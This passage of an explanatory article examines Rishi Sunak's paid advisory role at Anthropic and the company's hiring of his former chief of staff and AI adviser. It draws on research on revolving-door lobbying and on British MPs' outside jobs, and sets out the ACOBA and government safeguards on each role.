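Even if Sunak never thought about his next job while in office, other ministers can see what these jobs are worth. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, made tens of millions of dollars running public affairs at Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to The Guardian's *From Nvidia to OpenAI, Silicon Valley Woos Westminster*. OpenAI hired George Osborne, a former chancellor, in late 2025.

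### What does Anthropic get from him?

Alex Sobel, an MP on a parliamentary committee investigating AI and human rights, told The Guardian that technology companies "may be using their huge buying power to water down" regulation by hiring senior figures from past governments. Cunliffe wondered what Anthropic and Microsoft were paying a former prime minister for, if not his contacts and insight into policy. She questioned how useful those contacts and that insight were under a Labour government with different priorities.

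Research on American lobbyists helps separate the value of contacts from the value of experience. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, studied lobbyists who had worked for members of Congress and compared the revenue each brought in before and after the politician left office. The lobbyist's knowledge of Washington stayed the same, so a sudden fall in revenue would show what clients had been paying for the connection.

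Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue once that senator left office. Their revenue fell immediately and stayed down, and the drop was larger when the senator had been more senior or had sat on more powerful committees. Clients were therefore paying for access to particular people. But expertise and other contacts could explain much of the roughly three-quarters of revenue that remained.

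The study supports the argument that Sunak's connections had lost value by the time Anthropic hired him. His ministerial colleagues lost office with him in July 2024, before the company approached him. But British civil servants stay in their jobs when the government changes, so he would still have known many of the officials. And if Labour ministers were keeping in touch with him, as Ahmed reported, he had more access than one would expect from the change of government alone.

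The finding applies less directly to the job itself. The American lobbyists sold contact with politicians, whereas Sunak could not lobby for Anthropic during most of the year for which he declared pay. The study also measured what clients paid, not whether they got the laws they wanted.

The Spectator Australia's *Why Big Tech keeps hiring Britain's former politicians* (2026) offers a different explanation, which could explain why companies hire people who are not allowed to lobby. It argues that technology companies want legitimacy, "not political muscle, but political manners", and that former British politicians make them look credible and governable to the state. A lobbying ban would not prevent this, because the adviser need not contact officials, who only have to know that the founder of the AI Safety Institute works for Anthropic. The theory is plausible but untested, as the magazine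 gives no example of an official who trusted a company more for this reason.

A more favourable view is that Anthropic needs people who understand how governments think about dangerous technology. City AM argued that access alone did not explain why these jobs were becoming more senior. Companies face rules that governments are still writing, and misjudging a government's attitude can cost them billions of pounds. Sunak had dealt with such questions as prime minister. If his advice helped Anthropic handle the risks of its models better, the public could benefit too.

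This defence is hard to reconcile with the safeguards. Sunak's most distinctive experience was in British AI policy, and until July 2026 ACOBA's conditions prevented him from advising on much of it. That left Anthropic with his views on economics and geopolitics, which are useful but available from many other people. The public record does not show whether the company valued those views highly, also valued his name, or expected him to be more useful later.

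Sunak's decision to give his pay to charity does not reduce whatever influence Anthropic gained. He gives up the personal profit, but the company still receives his advice, an association with a former prime minister and a claim on his goodwill. He also has some reason to care how much the donation is worth, because he promised it to a charity he helped to found.

### A paid adviser in the House of Commons

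Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to support an immediate ban on MPs taking paid advisory or consultancy roles. Sunak took such a role the following year, when the rules still allowed it. An MP can vote on laws that affect the company paying him, question ministers about them and talk to colleagues who are deciding policy.

Cunliffe's own objection was about Sunak's constituents in Richmond and Northallerton. She suspected that he would find advising global companies more stimulating than answering letters about housing. Anthropic accounts for only a small part of the time he spends on outside work. By Sunak's estimates, his work for Anthropic, Microsoft and *The Sunday Times* comes to roughly eight hours a week, most of it spent on his newspaper column. That total excludes his work for Goldman Sachs and his speeches.

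There is some evidence that outside jobs change what MPs do in Parliament. *Politicians' Private Sector Jobs and Parliamentary Behavior* (2022), by the political scientist Simon Weschle, found that members of the governing Conservative Party asked roughly 60% more parliamentary questions while they held a private job. Weschle tracked British MPs as they took and left private jobs, and compared the changes in their behaviour with those of MPs whose employment had not changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between the two groups, such as some MPs always being more active than others, and trends that affect everyone.

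MPs can use parliamentary questions to get information from government departments that a company might find useful, so an MP can help an employer without asking a minister for a favour. But the study's result concerns members of the governing party, and Sunak is now in opposition. It is also an average across many kinds of jobs, few of which came with a written promise to stay out of British policy. The study is a good reason to check Sunak's behaviour but weak evidence about what he has done. Parliament publishes MPs' questions, so anyone can look for a change in his after October 2025.

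Private messages are much harder to check. In 2020 David Cameron, another former prime minister, was a paid adviser to the finance company Greensill Capital. He texted Sunak, who was then chancellor, asking for help getting the company into a Covid lending scheme. The Treasury eventually refused. Cameron had left office in 2016, so his two-year lobbying ban had expired. The anti-corruption group Transparency International wrote about the affair in *Lobby Actually*. It complained that the public largely did not know who was trying to influence the government, and said Britain had weaker controls on the revolving door than Canada, Ireland or the United States.

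Cameron's messages got a chancellor's attention but not the decision he wanted. He had left the Commons by then, so its ban on paid lobbying did not apply to him. Sunak's seat in Parliament gives him more ways to help a company than Cameron had, but it also means the ban applies to him.

### Several people from the same circle

Sunak is one of several people from his government with links to Anthropic. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (2026) described them as part of an "arsenal". It argued that British start-ups would now have to compete for government contracts with a company whose lobbyist could phone every senior politician and official who mattered.

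| | Work for Sunak | Link to Anthropic | How he or the government handled the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam Booth-Smith | Chief of staff | Joined external affairs in 2025 | Six conditions from ACOBA |
| Matt Clifford | AI adviser who helped organise the summit | Became managing director of international affairs in 2026 | Limits on his work at a public agency, then resignation |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the AI taskforce | Early investor | Sold his shares in 2023 |

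Booth-Smith advised Sunak at the Treasury before running his Downing Street office from October 2022 to July 2024, according to *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*, a profile by Cambridge University's Bennett School. He also sits in the House of Lords. He told ACOBA that he had applied for an advertised, full-time job at Anthropic. His only previous contact with the company was the May 2023 meeting between Sunak and the AI chief executives, where he was a silent observer.

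Booth-Smith's job was closer to lobbying than Sunak's. It involved helping to develop Anthropic's policies and introducing the company to organisations across Europe. ACOBA's letter on the job, *Business appointment application* (2025), noted that Anthropic was building a British presence partly to promote its services to the government. The Cabinet Office warned that Booth-Smith might use his contacts and his understanding of government contracts to help the company win more of them.

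Three of ACOBA's six conditions were essentially the same as Sunak's: the bans on using privileged information, lobbying the UK government and advising on its contracts. For two years after leaving government Booth-Smith also could not:

- advise on policies he had been specifically involved in, or where he had dealt with the client in office;
- lobby contacts he had made in other governments and organisations to win business for Anthropic;
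- have any engagement with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf.

ACOBA banned Booth-Smith, Sunak's chief of staff, from lobbying foreign contacts but did not put that ban in Sunak's letter, although a former prime minister presumably knows more foreign leaders. The final condition in Booth-Smith's letter differed little in practice from Sunak's, which only stopped Sunak from initiating contact. Booth-Smith's looks stricter, but ACOBA told him that he could respond if the government approached him first. Booth-Smith's two-year conditions ended around July 2026, about the same time as Sunak's. As a peer, Booth-Smith remains subject to the Lords' ban on paid lobbying.

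Clifford's case caused more trouble because he tried to hold a public post and the Anthropic job at the same time. Since 2022 he had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. He had also advised Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor as prime minister, on AI. His plan for the Starmer government led to a £500 million fund for British AI, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. At Anthropic he would lead the company's work with governments outside North America, including Britain's. He said he was joining because people everywhere wanted "real agency over how this technology is built and used", and added, according to The Stack, that Anthropic took this seriously.

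Officials cleared the overlap between Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic before the public knew about it. They learned of his plans on 31 July 2026, assessed them under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to help the company. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), later told MPs that the department's most senior official had approved the arrangement. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said the two roles would not conflict.

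Clifford's move became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the government what assessment it had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and how it would maintain confidence in ARIA's independence. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

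ARIA funds a lot of work that uses AI, so its chair could learn useful things about Anthropic's competitors, even from projects that never mention Anthropic. openDemocracy pointed out that Anthropic had been buying start-ups, and that ARIA's chair might see confidential information about British companies Anthropic wanted to acquire.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work. Stan (2026), in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, noted that The Guardian had said he was forced out under pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. Clifford told openDemocracy that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts may be accurate, since public criticism can make it untenable to stay in a post even if nobody demands a resignation. Jones (2026), in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair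 over Anthropic role*, reported that Onwurah called the decision "right" but said that "important questions remain".

Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. For those two months, the government imposed tighter safeguards than those McDonald described from August. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and he had to avoid decisions on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit the company. ARIA also had to report to the department every fortnight. McDonald ordered a review of how his department handles conflicts of interest, but did not directly answer Onwurah's question about conflicts too serious to manage.

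McDonald also did not mention any limit on Clifford lobbying British ministers for Anthropic, apart from a ban on using his position at ARIA to promote the company. The American research on lobbyists therefore applies better to Clifford than to Sunak. Clifford's job is to deal with governments, and he recently worked for Starmer's. Starmer is no longer prime minister, but his party is still in power.

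Hogarth, by contrast, had invested early in Anthropic but sold his shares in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest when Sunak asked him to lead the government's work on AI safety. He said on the podcast *The Amol Rajan Connection* that this had cost him $10 million or more. Τζαγκαράκη (2026) reported his remarks in *Πούλησε τις μετοχές της Anthropic για να δουλέψει στον Σούνακ*, for the Greek site NewsIT, two days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The figure is his own estimate, and most of the loss must come from the company's growth since he sold.

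The man Sunak had appointed to examine AI companies is the clearest example of someone removing a conflict of interest instead of managing it. He gave up his financial interest in Anthropic before he had any power over the company. Sunak acquired his own interest after he had left office, when he could no longer make decisions about Anthropic, so he had less need to avoid it. But Sunak was still an MP, and his appointee had accepted a stricter standard.

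These links do not show that the group works together. Booth-Smith answered an advertisement, Anthropic approached Sunak, and Hogarth has never worked for the company as far as the public record shows. Britain also has few people with senior experience of both government and AI, so an AI company recruiting there will keep finding people who know one another. Still, ACOBA and the government assessed each job separately, and neither published an assessment of what Anthropic might gain by employing a former prime minister, his chief of staff and his AI adviser at the same time. Even if each man kept to his own conditions, the company could learn a good deal about the British government from the three of them together.

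So far, these hires have not led Anthropic to cooperate with Britain on everything. In the week that Clifford resigned from ARIA, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic's refusal to let the AI Security Institute test its latest model had raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review the most advanced models. Anthropic could refuse without lobbying anyone because testing in Britain was still voluntary, as it had been under Sunak.
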